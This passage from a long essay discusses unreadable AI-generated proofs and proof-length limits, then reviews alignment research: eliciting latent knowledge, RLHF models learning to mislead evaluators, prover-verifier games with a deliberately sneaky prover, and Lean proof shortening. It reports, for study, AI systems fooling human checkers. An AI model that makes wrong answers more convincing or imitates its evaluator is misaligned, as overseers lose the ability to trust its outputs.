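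Gamburd anticipates the reply that mathematicians routinely accept results they haven't checked. The essay's answer is that those results are like promissory notes, because anyone with the training could ask to see the demonstration. That isn't possible with a proof nobody can read. De Toffoli and Duede later raised a similar complaint about the Riemann proof.

It is hard to say which side of Gamburd's line the Riemann proof falls on. Specialists have begun to explain it, so it may turn out to be a promissory note with a long delay. If mathematicians waited to accept it, they would also have to go on treating its consequences as unproved. The comparison with a priesthood is a poor fit for checking whether a proof is correct, because anyone with a suitable computer can run the checkers. It fits explanation better, since people who want to know what a machine's proof means may depend on those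 with access to the machine.

The essay is more persuasive about incentives. Gamburd notes that training rewards a proof for passing a kernel's check but not for satisfying a reader. If companies want mathematicians' recognition, they have a reason to care about readers as long as mathematicians withhold that recognition until they get an explanation. This would work only if the refusal were fairly widespread. The Lean and Mathlib communities didn't wait for an explanation of the Riemann proof, but they certified only that it was correct, and a prize committee or a journal could still ask for an explanation.

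Levent Doğan raised a different objection that September, in answer to a declaration by twenty-five Fields medallists. He asked, in a question quoted in Gamburd's notes, why machines should remain unable to explain. The question applies equally to the essay. A mathematician who rejects a proof because no one can explain it may be rejecting one that the next model could explain in a week. By Gamburd's third-hand account, Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, said that understanding will now come after the proof rather than before it. On that view, people can accept the certificate and then start trying to understand it, as Klainerman hopes to do with AI proofs he finds interesting.

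A defender of the standard can grant all of this and still worry about what happens after a theorem is accepted. Whoever explains it then gets less credit than whoever proved it, if Bessis is right, and students have less reason to learn the subject. The ability to read proofs could fade before anybody noticed it was needed, and rebuilding it takes years of training. An opponent can value understanding and object only to making it a condition of acceptance. Mathematicians used the classification of finite simple groups for decades, though hardly anyone had read the whole proof, and people can use a true theorem now while they wait for the explanation.

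### What better machine explanations would settle

Part of this dispute is about what machines will be able to do. The evidence so far is mixed. Vakil's team learned something from Gemini's proof, while Moshkovitz needed another AI model to get through OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares the results cited in AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. The citations in different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to those in the human proofs, and this held across models. An unfamiliar style can make a proof harder to follow, but the comparison doesn't show that the AI proofs explained less, and other people could prove the same propositions differently from Euclid.

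In August 2026, Gowers proposed a more direct test of whether machines can prove theorems by methods that are "new and surprising but that with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". If machines regularly pass it, Doğan's question will have been a good one, and Gamburd's sanction will rarely apply. If they don't, people will have to choose much more often than they do now between theorems they can use and theorems they can follow. What happens to doctoral students would show whether Klainerman's fear about training is justified.

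No such discovery would settle some other disagreements. Gamburd quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks it a mistake to find a task meaningless because an AI could do it better. Amodei could spend a day cycling up a mountain without minding that others are faster. Chess players, similarly, have kept playing since AlphaZero. Gamburd doesn't deny this, but replies that people never relied on chess or mountain biking as proof that they could find out the truth for themselves. He and Amodei could agree on every fact about what machines can do and still disagree about how much it matters to lose that proof.

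If a machine could explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in an afternoon to anyone with a mathematics degree, the theorem would no longer be beyond anyone's comprehension in Gamburd's sense. By Thurston's measure, the progress would depend on how many people spent an afternoon learning the proof, and an engineer who wanted only a bound on the primes would still have no reason to learn it.

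## Whether the wanted form can be specified

Before a machine can explain a proof to someone in an afternoon, somebody has to tell it what would count as an explanation. The argument that this is possible has three premises: people share a standard for the answers they want, and it stays the same long enough to aim at; someone can write the standard down, or a program can learn it from people's judgements; and an answer meeting the standard exists. A designer needs all three, because even a perfect description of a readable proof is useless if the theorem has no readable proof.

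### Tao's five attempts

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, tries to write down what mathematicians want from solving problems. The essay grew out of his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. He states a goal, points out how someone could meet it without giving mathematicians what they wanted, and then amends the goal.

Tao starts with the goal of solving as many unsolved problems as possible. People who pursue only that goal produce many wrong solutions, and any mathematician with a public email address already gets a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. So Tao adds that someone must verify the solutions. A machine can still meet this revised goal with a long, correct proof that nobody understands. Tao wrote in August 2026 that this might soon happen with a major result, and Alpöge released the Riemann proof three months later.

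The next version requires authors to communicate their results so that other mathematicians understand them. AI systems already write with almost flawless grammar and formatting, but Tao finds that they often dwell on trivial steps, hurry past the new ones, and tend to leave out the overview a reader needs to decide whether to go on. Even a well-written proof may change nothing if nobody takes it up, so he adds that mathematicians should digest and accept the result. In the last version, which he labels "final attempt?", the result should also become part of the standard theory of its field, in its natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

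Tao thinks mathematicians rarely had to spell these goals out because progress on one usually brought progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often invented a technique, which other people then learned, taught to students and wrote textbooks about, so the number of solved problems was a usable proxy for the other goals. Tao expects that when people optimise hard for one or two goals, progress on those will no longer bring progress on the rest, as Goodhart's law predicts. He thinks AI makes this likely because generative AI is built to produce results that look good, which makes it unusually good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for, and because AI companies profit from achievements that are easy to count and quote.

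The essay doesn't measure how closely the goals went together before AI, and Tao notes that proofs were already getting longer and referees were overloaded. His point about appearances fits a confident but wrong argument in prose better than it fits the Riemann proof, which didn't fool anyone about whether it was correct. Still, that proof is a very clear example of some goals being met without others.

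### Proofs that are too easy to read

Tao also warns that a proof can be "too slickly written", so that the routine steps and the hard ones look equally easy. When a person writes a proof, the hard parts usually show signs of difficulty, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma, or a paragraph that the author has clearly rewritten several times. Readers can use these signs to see where to slow down. An AI system that polishes the text may remove them along with the typos, leaving a proof that is easy to read but hard to learn from.

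A twenty-page proof might have only one new idea, in Lemma 9. In the author's draft, Lemma 9 takes four pages and begins with a warning that the obvious approach fails. In the polished version, every lemma takes a page and has the same calm tone. Readers would probably rate the polished version as clearer, but they might finish it without noticing that Lemma 9 contains the new idea.

Tao's evidence is mostly his own experience. As a young mathematician, he filled a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. Readers who gave up on Bourgain might draw a different lesson. An author who knows which parts are hard can also say so, which would keep the useful part of the difficulty and spare readers the rest. His warning seems to apply more to text that gives everything equal weight than to clear text.

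### Whether people want the same thing

Mathematicians agree closely when they rank proofs of the same theorem by how much each explains, though they disagree widely when they describe a single proof. Their agreement is sufficient to judge which of two answers is better, but perhaps not to judge when an answer is good enough.

Tao presents his amendments as goals that mathematicians always had but never stated. This is plausible for the requirement that proofs be correct. It is less certain for the later amendments, since an engineer who needs a bound on the primes would want nothing beyond "verify". Mathematicians also differ about what to emphasise. Avigad's *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026) argues for a more expansive and optimistic view of what AI can do for mathematics.

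A person's standard for an answer can depend on what they have learned. Timothy Chow recalls in *What is a closed-form number?* that he liked exact answers in high school and was frustrated by equations such as x + eˣ = 0. Mathematicians can write its only real solution, about −0.567, as −W(1), where W is the Lambert function, defined by W(x) · e^(W(x)) = x. Chow doubts that this would satisfy most high-school students, because W can't be built from the functions they know. Someone who uses W every week might well accept it.

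At college Chow learned a proof that the solutions of 2x⁵ − 10x + 5 = 0 can't be written with arithmetic and roots. He writes that this probably should have satisfied him, but it didn't, because he would also have accepted trigonometric functions. For example, he thought tan(π/15) was a perfectly good solution to a fourth-degree equation. He didn't realize that his question was broader than the one the theorem settled until he saw an answer and was still dissatisfied, which is also how Tao's list grew.

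### Rules, ratings and acceptance

If a group of readers does share a standard, they could state it as an explicit rule, train a program on their ratings to score answers, or let a community decide over time which answers to accept.

A rule for the form of an answer can be exact and still omit requirements its author didn't think of. Chow's definition of a closed-form number is precise enough for mathematicians to prove things about it. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, the solution of x + eˣ = 0 has no closed form in his sense, so there is no point in asking a machine for one. But the definition doesn't limit length, so an expression a thousand pages long would qualify. Adding a limit would create a different problem. Gottlob Frege wrote in 1893 that the length of a proof "ought not to be measured by the yard", because an author can make a proof look short by skipping steps (quoted in Buss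 2021, *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*).

Tao proposes a rule that tests authors instead of texts. If the authors can't give a clear, correct and properly attributed talk on their result at an expert level, they shouldn't publish it, even if a program has verified the proof. Polishing the text wouldn't help them pass. Alpöge would probably have failed in November, since he said he hadn't mastered much of the mathematics in the Riemann proof. But someone still has to judge whether a talk is clear. The rule also leaves out explanations by other people, such as Thorne's lecture on that proof.

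With a learned score, nobody has to put the standard into words, because the program finds features that go with high ratings. It can't learn about anything the raters didn't see, which is why the readability score for formulas doesn't account for what the variables mean. It also can't easily learn about effects that appear later. Someone who has just read the polished version of the twenty-page proof doesn't know what they failed to learn from it. Ratings collected a month later, after readers had tried to use Lemma 9 in their own work, might be the opposite.

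Acceptance by a community can reflect all of this, including reasons nobody has listed. Tao argues that authors and their tools can encourage acceptance but can't optimise it, because it depends on what other people decide to do with the result. This makes it less vulnerable to Goodhart's law than a published rule or a fixed score. It also makes acceptance a poor instruction to give a machine, since the verdict may take years and doesn't show which features of the proof led to it.

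A community can also fail to accept a result for reasons unrelated to its quality. Tao expects proofs to pile up faster than people can verify them, write them up, referee them and work them into the theory, so a proof may go unread only because nobody had time. A community can also accept a flawed proof, as happened with Kempe's for eleven years until Heawood found the gap. Tao suggests that journals use AI tools to filter out submissions with missing verification or incoherent writing, and leave the final decision to human referees. This is probably the sensible way to combine the three routes, because applying rules and scores takes little of the experts' limited time.

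### Short theorems with enormous proofs

People who ask for a readable proof assume that one exists. Logicians have shown that in any fixed system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some short theorems have only enormous proofs.

*Long and short proofs* (Calude and Staiger, 2022) argues that no function a computer can calculate gives an upper limit on the length of proof a theorem needs, based on the theorem's own length. If n² were such a limit, every theorem with 100 symbols would have a proof shorter than 10,000 symbols. A program could then decide whether a given statement is a theorem by generating every string of symbols below the limit and checking whether one of them is a proof. But no program can decide this for every statement of arithmetic, so n² can't be a limit, and the same reasoning rules out every other computable function. The argument applies to Peano arithmetic, the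 usual axioms for whole numbers, and to standard set theory. It doesn't apply to elementary Euclidean geometry or to arithmetic with addition alone, because programs can decide every statement in those.

Kurt Gödel's speed-up theorem, stated in 1936, compares proof lengths in systems of different strength. In first-order arithmetic, statements can be about all numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds statements about all sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds statements about all sets of those sets, and so on. At each step up, some already provable theorems get much shorter proofs, and no computable function of the new proof's length bounds the length of the shortest old one. Gödel measured length in steps and never published a proof of the theorem. Others proved versions that measured length in symbols or restricted the language. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994)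 gave the first publicly known proof of the original claim.

An artificial example is the statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than 10⁸⁰ symbols", which logicians can express as a statement about numbers. If it had such a proof, Peano arithmetic would contradict itself. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true. It then also has a proof in Peano arithmetic, which checks every string with fewer than 10⁸⁰ symbols, but that proof has at least that many symbols itself, roughly the number of particles in the universe. Anyone allowed to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent can use the short argument in this paragraph instead.

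The logician Harvey Friedman found more natural cases. In *length of proofs*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, he calls short theorems with extremely long proofs a central theme of his work, and mentions finite forms of Kruskal's theorem about trees. One of these says that if a sequence of trees is long enough, and the kth tree has at most k + 10 points, some tree fits inside a later one. Its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic has more symbols than a tower of a thousand twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), but it has a short proof in second-order arithmetic.

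George Boolos devised a case in which the missing ingredient is a single idea. Define a function by

f(x, 1) = 2,
f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2,
f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y)).

The function f grows so fast that f(2, 4) is 16, f(3, 4) is 65,536, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. If the number 1 has some property, and whenever a number has it the next one does too, then f(5, 5) must have it. In first-order logic without lemmas, the proof has to go through every number from 1 to f(5, 5) in turn, and there isn't enough matter in the universe to write that down.

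The short proof calls a property inductive if 1 has it and, whenever a number has it, the next number does too. It shows that f(5, 5) has every inductive property, without counting up to it. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave this problem to several automated theorem provers. The provers failed without help, but found the necessary lemmas and a short proof when the researchers supplied two definitions. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) adds that lemmas alone would not have been enough for the first-order version, because the lemma it needs is about all properties, and first-order logic can't express that.

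These results rule out a promise that every theorem will have a readable proof in a given system. They don't imply that the Riemann hypothesis, or any other particular statement people care about, lacks one. Mathematicians can move to a stronger system or introduce a new concept, as Boolos did. Calude and Staiger point out that some trivial truths need proofs as long as those of the hardest theorems, so a long proof isn't a sign of depth. A specification that limits proof length works best if it lets the machine introduce definitions, though the reader then has to learn them.

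A short proof can also exist without anyone being able to find it. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols. If the time grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' mental work on yes-or-no questions. Buss argues against this because he considers mathematics inherently hard, even for people and machines together. The AI proofs of 2026 make that premise somewhat harder to defend, but they don't refute it, because solving many hard problems doesn't show how the time grows with n across all problems.

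### What happens in practice

The theorems people reach may have unusually compressible proofs. *Compression is all you need* (2026) proposes that human mathematics is the part of formal mathematics that people can compress by building definitions, lemmas and theorems on top of one another. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) compares this to decimal notation, which replaces a row of a million strokes with seven digits. It predicts that AI systems will need compressible mathematics too, since even a system a billion times faster than a person couldn't handle a proof with 10¹⁰⁰ steps. If that is right, machines will seldom produce a theorem whose shortest proof is astronomically long. But they can still handle many proofs that people can't read, including the Riemann proof.

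*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) estimates how much shorter existing proofs could be. It replaces every use of a lemma with the lemma's own proof, then measures how much repetition one could remove from the expanded proof and how much the author did remove. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the possible compression, and research code written by people achieves 61%. AI-written proofs have two to four times as much compression available as Mathlib's. Among the AI-written collections, the formalisation of sphere packing achieves the smallest share of its possible compression. Many machine proofs therefore have shorter versions, but the measure counts only repetition and would miss a new idea like Boolos's definition.

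### Integrals and random strings

The limit that Joseph Liouville found in the 1830s is more specific. An elementary function is one that you can build from x and constants in finitely many steps with arithmetic, roots and other algebraic functions, exponentials and logarithms. Liouville proved that if an elementary function has an elementary integral, that integral has the form

v + c₁ log u₁ + … + cₙ log uₙ,

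where the c's are constants and v and the u's use only the ingredients of the original function. There are few enough candidates that one can often rule them all out.

For e^(x²), the theorem implies that an elementary integral would have to be r · e^(x²), where r is one polynomial divided by another. Differentiating this and comparing it with e^(x²) gives r′ + 2xr = 1. If r is a nonzero polynomial, 2xr contains a higher power of x than r′ does, so the sum can't be 1. If r has a denominator that doesn't cancel, the denominator's factors appear to higher powers in r′ than in 2xr, so the sum still has a denominator and can't be 1 either. No r works, so e^(x²) has no elementary integral. For 2x · e^(x²), the equation becomes r′ + 2xr = 2x, and r = 1 solves it.

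No machine will ever find an elementary formula for the integral of e^(x²), because Liouville's theorem rules one out. The theorem still allows other kinds of answer. A computer can calculate the area under the curve between any two points as accurately as anyone likes, and mathematicians have named the closely related integral of e^(−x²) the error function, up to a constant factor. Sometimes a particular value is simple even though the general formula isn't elementary. For example, the whole area under e^(−x²) is exactly √π. According to *Integrability in Finite Terms And Actions of Lie Groups* (2018), algorithms based on Liouville's theorem can take any function in certain large classes and either find an elementary formula for its integral or prove that there is none. For those functions, a request for either a formula or a proof that none exists can always be met.

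The third limit comes from counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions shorter than n − 10 symbols. Since each description picks out at most one string, fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten symbols. Most strings are therefore incompressible or nearly so. If you toss a coin a million times, the shortest rule that reproduces the results will almost certainly be about as long as the list of results.

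People seldom ask questions like that on purpose, though they come close when they ask for a formula that fits every point in noisy data. The list of primes below a million looks irregular, but a short program produces it. The 69-terabyte chess table also has a short description, namely the rules of chess and the method for filling in the table. But chess players want a plan they can follow at the board in a few minutes, and the counting argument has no bearing on whether such a plan exists. No program can find the shortest description of every string, so a specification should require an answer that is short enough, not the shortest.

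### Facts in an unfamiliar vocabulary

In one version of the problem, from AI alignment, people want a one-word answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor trained on camera footage forecasts what the camera will show under each plan, and the system carries out the plan whose forecast looks best to people. That plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a convincing picture in front of the camera. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the trick. People want to ask it whether the diamond is still in the vault.

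The researchers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions. They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer. Two different reporters would answer these training questions perfectly. One, the direct translator, puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only on tricks that people can't detect, which are the cases that matter. If people mislabel even one training example because the video fooled them, the human simulator fits the data better.

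Everyone involved agrees on what they want and can state it in a sentence, but their labels fit two standards equally well. This is a problem for the premise that a program can learn a standard from judgements.

A penalty on length favours the direct translator only if it is shorter than the alternative, which has to contain a model of a person. That depends on how the predictor represents the world. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator can search the points for a diamond. If it works with atoms or fields, or with abstractions that people don't have, the translator could be far longer. If a model of a human observer takes 10 million symbols, the penalty would favour a translator of 1 million symbols but not one of 100 million. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit on how long the translator could get as predictors grow, and they suspect that language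 models already do some of their thinking in ways that "may not have short explanations". They find a penalty on computing time more promising, because a translator could reuse work that the predictor has already done, but they don't show that it would always be enough.

One objection is that these stories describe the worst case and don't show that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues accept this, but want a method that would work however capable AI systems become. They think installing more cameras could help, but would rather not depend on staying ahead of a system that searches for plans to fool them. They also suggest that people might recognise the right translation because everything would "click into place", though nobody has described a reliable test for that.

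Some later evidence suggests that translations can be short. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Collin Burns and colleagues, who found directions in a language model's internal activity that recover information about what is true, without giving their method the answers. Such a direction is a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, which is about as short as a translation could be. But researchers can test the method only on questions whose answers they already know. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows mathematically that the ambiguity in people's feedback disappears if they have a suitable translation from the AI system's concepts to their own, but it doesn't show how to get one.

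Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on training with feedback. In their example, an AI system learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the system may have learned to predict what the engineer would say, and it will then mislabel code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The theorem covers any training that depends only on behaviour and has no preference among systems that do equally well. If the evaluator would make mistakes outside the training cases, such training may produce a system that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible will imitate the evaluator.

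The title is stronger than the result. The theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, not that it is unlikely, and it doesn't cover methods that examine a system's internal activity or favour honest systems in some other way. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the problem of translation. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that corresponds to nothing in one's own model of the world. This problem probably won't arise for a diamond, but it could easily arise for Süel, who wanted principles. A system might predict everything a cell does without representing anything a biologist would call a principle, and then it would have none to report even if it were honest.

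## Training systems to give answers in the wanted form

A system can learn to write readable answers even if nobody can define readability, as long as something scores its answers in place of a reader during training. Researchers have used weaker AI models, people's approval, and programs that count symbols. The choice matters because training raises that score by any means that works.

### A weaker model as the reader

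In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained a strong model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems, scoring only its final answers, which were single numbers that a program could check. The model got more answers right, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training. The researchers then gave contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many mistakes on the heavily trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones.

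The solutions had lost legibility, which is how easily a given reader can follow and check the reasoning. To restore it, Kirchner and colleagues used a method that Cem Anil and others had proposed in 2021. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much weaker model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be right. In most of the experiments, pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth as much computing power as pretraining the prover.

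The prover is rewarded for solutions that the verifier rates as correct, provided they are correct when it plays the helpful role and wrong when it plays the sneaky role. Each round starts by training the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, labeled correct or incorrect. The prover then trains against the new verifier. A trick that fooled the verifier in one round is less likely to work in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find subtler ones.

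Let V be the verifier's score for a solution, and V′ that score minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The reward is

V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution suits the role,
−V′ if V′ > 0 and it doesn't,
−1 if V′ ≤ 0.

Correct solutions suit the helpful role, and wrong ones suit the sneaky role. Suppose the prover writes four solutions, with an average score of 0.5:

| Solution | V | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
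|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Correct | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, an unconvincing correct solution receives a lower reward than a slightly convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They think the helpful and sneaky solutions came to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without finding any mistakes.

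Early sneaky solutions were often absurd. One solution to a problem about lemonade sales speculated about the seller's motives. A later one was for a problem in which two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, when a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the rooms correctly but gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it ends up with four gallons instead of three and $100 per flatmate instead of $75. The rest of the reasoning is sound, and someone in a hurry could easily miss the bad division.

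In the main human test, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgements, and the researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance. As training went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. But its accuracy had risen only about half as much as that of the model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

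Encouragingly, solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. But with a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and produced weak, garbled solutions. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were often correct but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues may not have found the best settings for those sizes, but anyone using the method would still need to work out which model is a good substitute for the intended reader. A model that stands in well for a contractor checking school arithmetic may be a poor guide to what a number theorist can follow.

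### People as the reader

Using people as the readers seems to avoid that problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how this affects people's ability to spot mistakes. Evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to judge either computer programs or answers to questions about a long passage.

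After the training, the model was better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18.3 on the programs.

The researchers also tried rewarding the model only when its answer was right or its program passed every test. The model was then right more often, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, its explanations, which earned no reward, were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

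People can approve of an answer for reasons unrelated to whether they understood it. Suppose a model is right half the time, and people approve of 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, or 65% overall. If the model learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve of 60% of them, its overall approval rises to 75%. To reach 75% by being right more often instead, it would have to be right 70% of the time.

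Now suppose the model's explanations become so clear that people approve of only 20% of its wrong answers. People can now judge its answers much more accurately, but its approval rate falls to 55%. Training on approval would push the model away from clear explanations, because they make mistakes easier to see.

The sneaky role in prover-verifier training is meant to prevent this, since the verifier keeps learning from the wrong answers that fooled it. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was right. In early rounds the prover soon found wrong solutions that scored well, and its accuracy fell below 20%. The verifier usually became harder to fool in later rounds, but people didn't get significantly better at judging the solutions. That last result is weak evidence because it comes from a small pilot study with design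 flaws.

Solutions can also look clear without being easy to use. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) examined 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and found that leading open models were relatively poor at writing reasoning that weaker models could use. It notes that reasoning can be coherent from line to line and still skip a step that only a strong model could fill in. A person might still judge such reasoning to be clear.

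### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated how much legibility worsens a model's answers, because they had used a single text as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested letting one model work in whatever way gives the best answers, then training another to write up the result. They also worried that a model trained to make its working look good might learn to hide its intentions there.

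Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then left it unchanged while they trained a translator to rewrite its working for a small verifier. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer, even when it is wrong. A sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer, as in the original method. On 1,024 test problems, the faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the pair lost almost no accuracy:

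| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

Making solutions legible reduces performance much more in the last row than in the 2024 experiment. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be partly because the single model couldn't do any separate working before writing its solution. They also used Llama 2, a small model from 2023, so the numbers may be quite different for current systems.

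Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their samples gives reason to doubt that they would. In the sample problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator gives 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then states the answer, 168, without showing the addition. Kim and Lee praise this version for getting straight to the point. But the sneaky translator gives the same two steps and the answer 126, so a reader has to work out the missing step to know which solution to believe. That is easy here, but in a harder problem the missing step might be the one the reader needs explained.

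The faithful translator can leave out steps because the training compares only its final answer with the solver's. It could also replace the solver's reasoning with a neater argument the solver never used. That may be fine for someone who only wants a good argument, but not for someone who wants to know how the system reached its answer.

Training a single model to give answers in the wanted form doesn't always make it less accurate. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that scores a model's intermediate claims as well as its final answer. In chess, a program can compare a model's estimate of White's chances with a chess engine's. Training on the choice of move alone produced better moves, but increased the error in these estimates by up to 112% and made the reasoning up to 69% less consistent. When the score included the claims, the moves stayed as good, the error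 in the estimates fell by up to 30%, and the reasoning became almost fully consistent again. The method also worked on mathematics problems.

The method needs intermediate claims that a program can check, and a correct estimate that White has a 60% chance of winning doesn't explain why. Still, the experiment suggests that the earlier loss of accuracy came partly from how Kirchner and colleagues trained their models, and that readable reasoning isn't inherently less accurate.

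Training for the right form from the start can also change which answer a system finds, as it did when Virgolin and colleagues evolved formulas against a learned readability score. A translator works from an existing answer, which may have no simple explanation, as seems true of the packing rule c14. But a translator can explain the same answer differently to an engineer and a student without solving the problem again.

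Of these experiments, only the one by Kirchner and colleagues tested whether training a model to be legible helped people check its solutions, and they trained one model both to solve the problems and to make its solutions legible. The evidence for translating solutions into a legible form afterwards is mainly that translation preserves accuracy.

### Rewriting formal proofs

Solving first and rewriting later is safer in Lean, because the kernel rejects any new version that doesn't prove the theorem. *ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2025) defined the task as taking a valid proof and finding another that does better on a chosen criterion. The system gave an existing language model, GPT-4o, information from Lean about the state of the proof after each step. Ahuja and colleagues report that it made proofs substantially shorter and more declarative, meaning they state more of their intermediate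 results.

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, went further and trained a model to shorten proofs. They measured length in Lean tokens, which are units such as names and symbols. For an old proof x and a new proof y, with lengths |x| and |y|, the reward was

(|x| − |y|) / |x|

if y was valid and no longer than x, and 0 otherwise. Cutting a proof from 200 tokens to 50 therefore earned 0.75. Since Lean can check validity and a program can count tokens, nobody had to write examples of good rewriting.

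They trained another version by expert iteration. The model attempted four shorter versions of each of about 145,000 proofs, and the researchers kept the shortest valid one if it was at least 20% shorter. They trained the model on these successes and repeated the process. The version trained with the reward did better with a single attempt, but its attempts were less varied. The largest reductions came from the expert-iteration model, which made many attempts, started again from the shortest valid proof, and did this eight times:

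| Source of the theorems | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Average reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (school competitions) | 334 | 75 | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench (a university competition) | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% |

The average PutnamBench proof shrank by only 45% in total tokens, because the longest proofs shrank least.

One of the shortened proofs concerns three equations:

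3a + b + c = −3,
a + 3b + c = 9,
a + b + 3c = 19.

The theorem is that abc = −56. The original Lean proof is clumsy and 214 tokens long, but a student could follow its plan. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b = a + 6, and subtracting it from the third gives c = a + 11. Substituting these into the first equation gives a = −4, so b = 2 and c = 7. The proof then multiplies the three numbers.

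The shortened proof has 11 tokens:

```
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

Here linarith is a tactic, a command that carries out part of a proof automatically. It searches for a combination of the known equations and inequalities that gives the desired result. For example, four times the first equation minus the other two gives 10a = −40. The next line replaces a with −4, and nlinarith, which can also multiply facts together, finishes the proof. The new version doesn't include the values b = 2 and c = 7, and it doesn't show how linarith found a.

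Experts may well prefer the short version, because solving three linear equations is routine. But the reward depends only on length, so it is just as high when a tactic hides the one step that readers need to see, which would make the proof too slick in Tao's terms.

Shorter proofs are often quicker for Lean to check, but not always. Gu and colleagues found that some shortened proofs took much longer to check because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a short command that tries every case. *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports only a weak correlation between length and checking time. Its system gives an existing language model advice from a collection of 9,237 rewriting strategies, each with notes on how much checking time it is likely to save and which versions of Lean it works with. The system shortened competition proofs by over 70% and proofs from research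 projects by over 20%.

Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, also tried to improve the structure of proofs. They trained a small model separately for each of three goals: using fewer tactics, naming fewer outside lemmas, and dividing proofs into more independent parts. Each measure has an obvious weakness. A proof can name fewer lemmas by calling simp, a tactic that finds and uses facts from the library without listing them. Dividing a proof into parts can make it longer, and in one of their examples a proof of barely two lines becomes a much longer one with two named steps. The longer proof helps only if the reader needed those steps.

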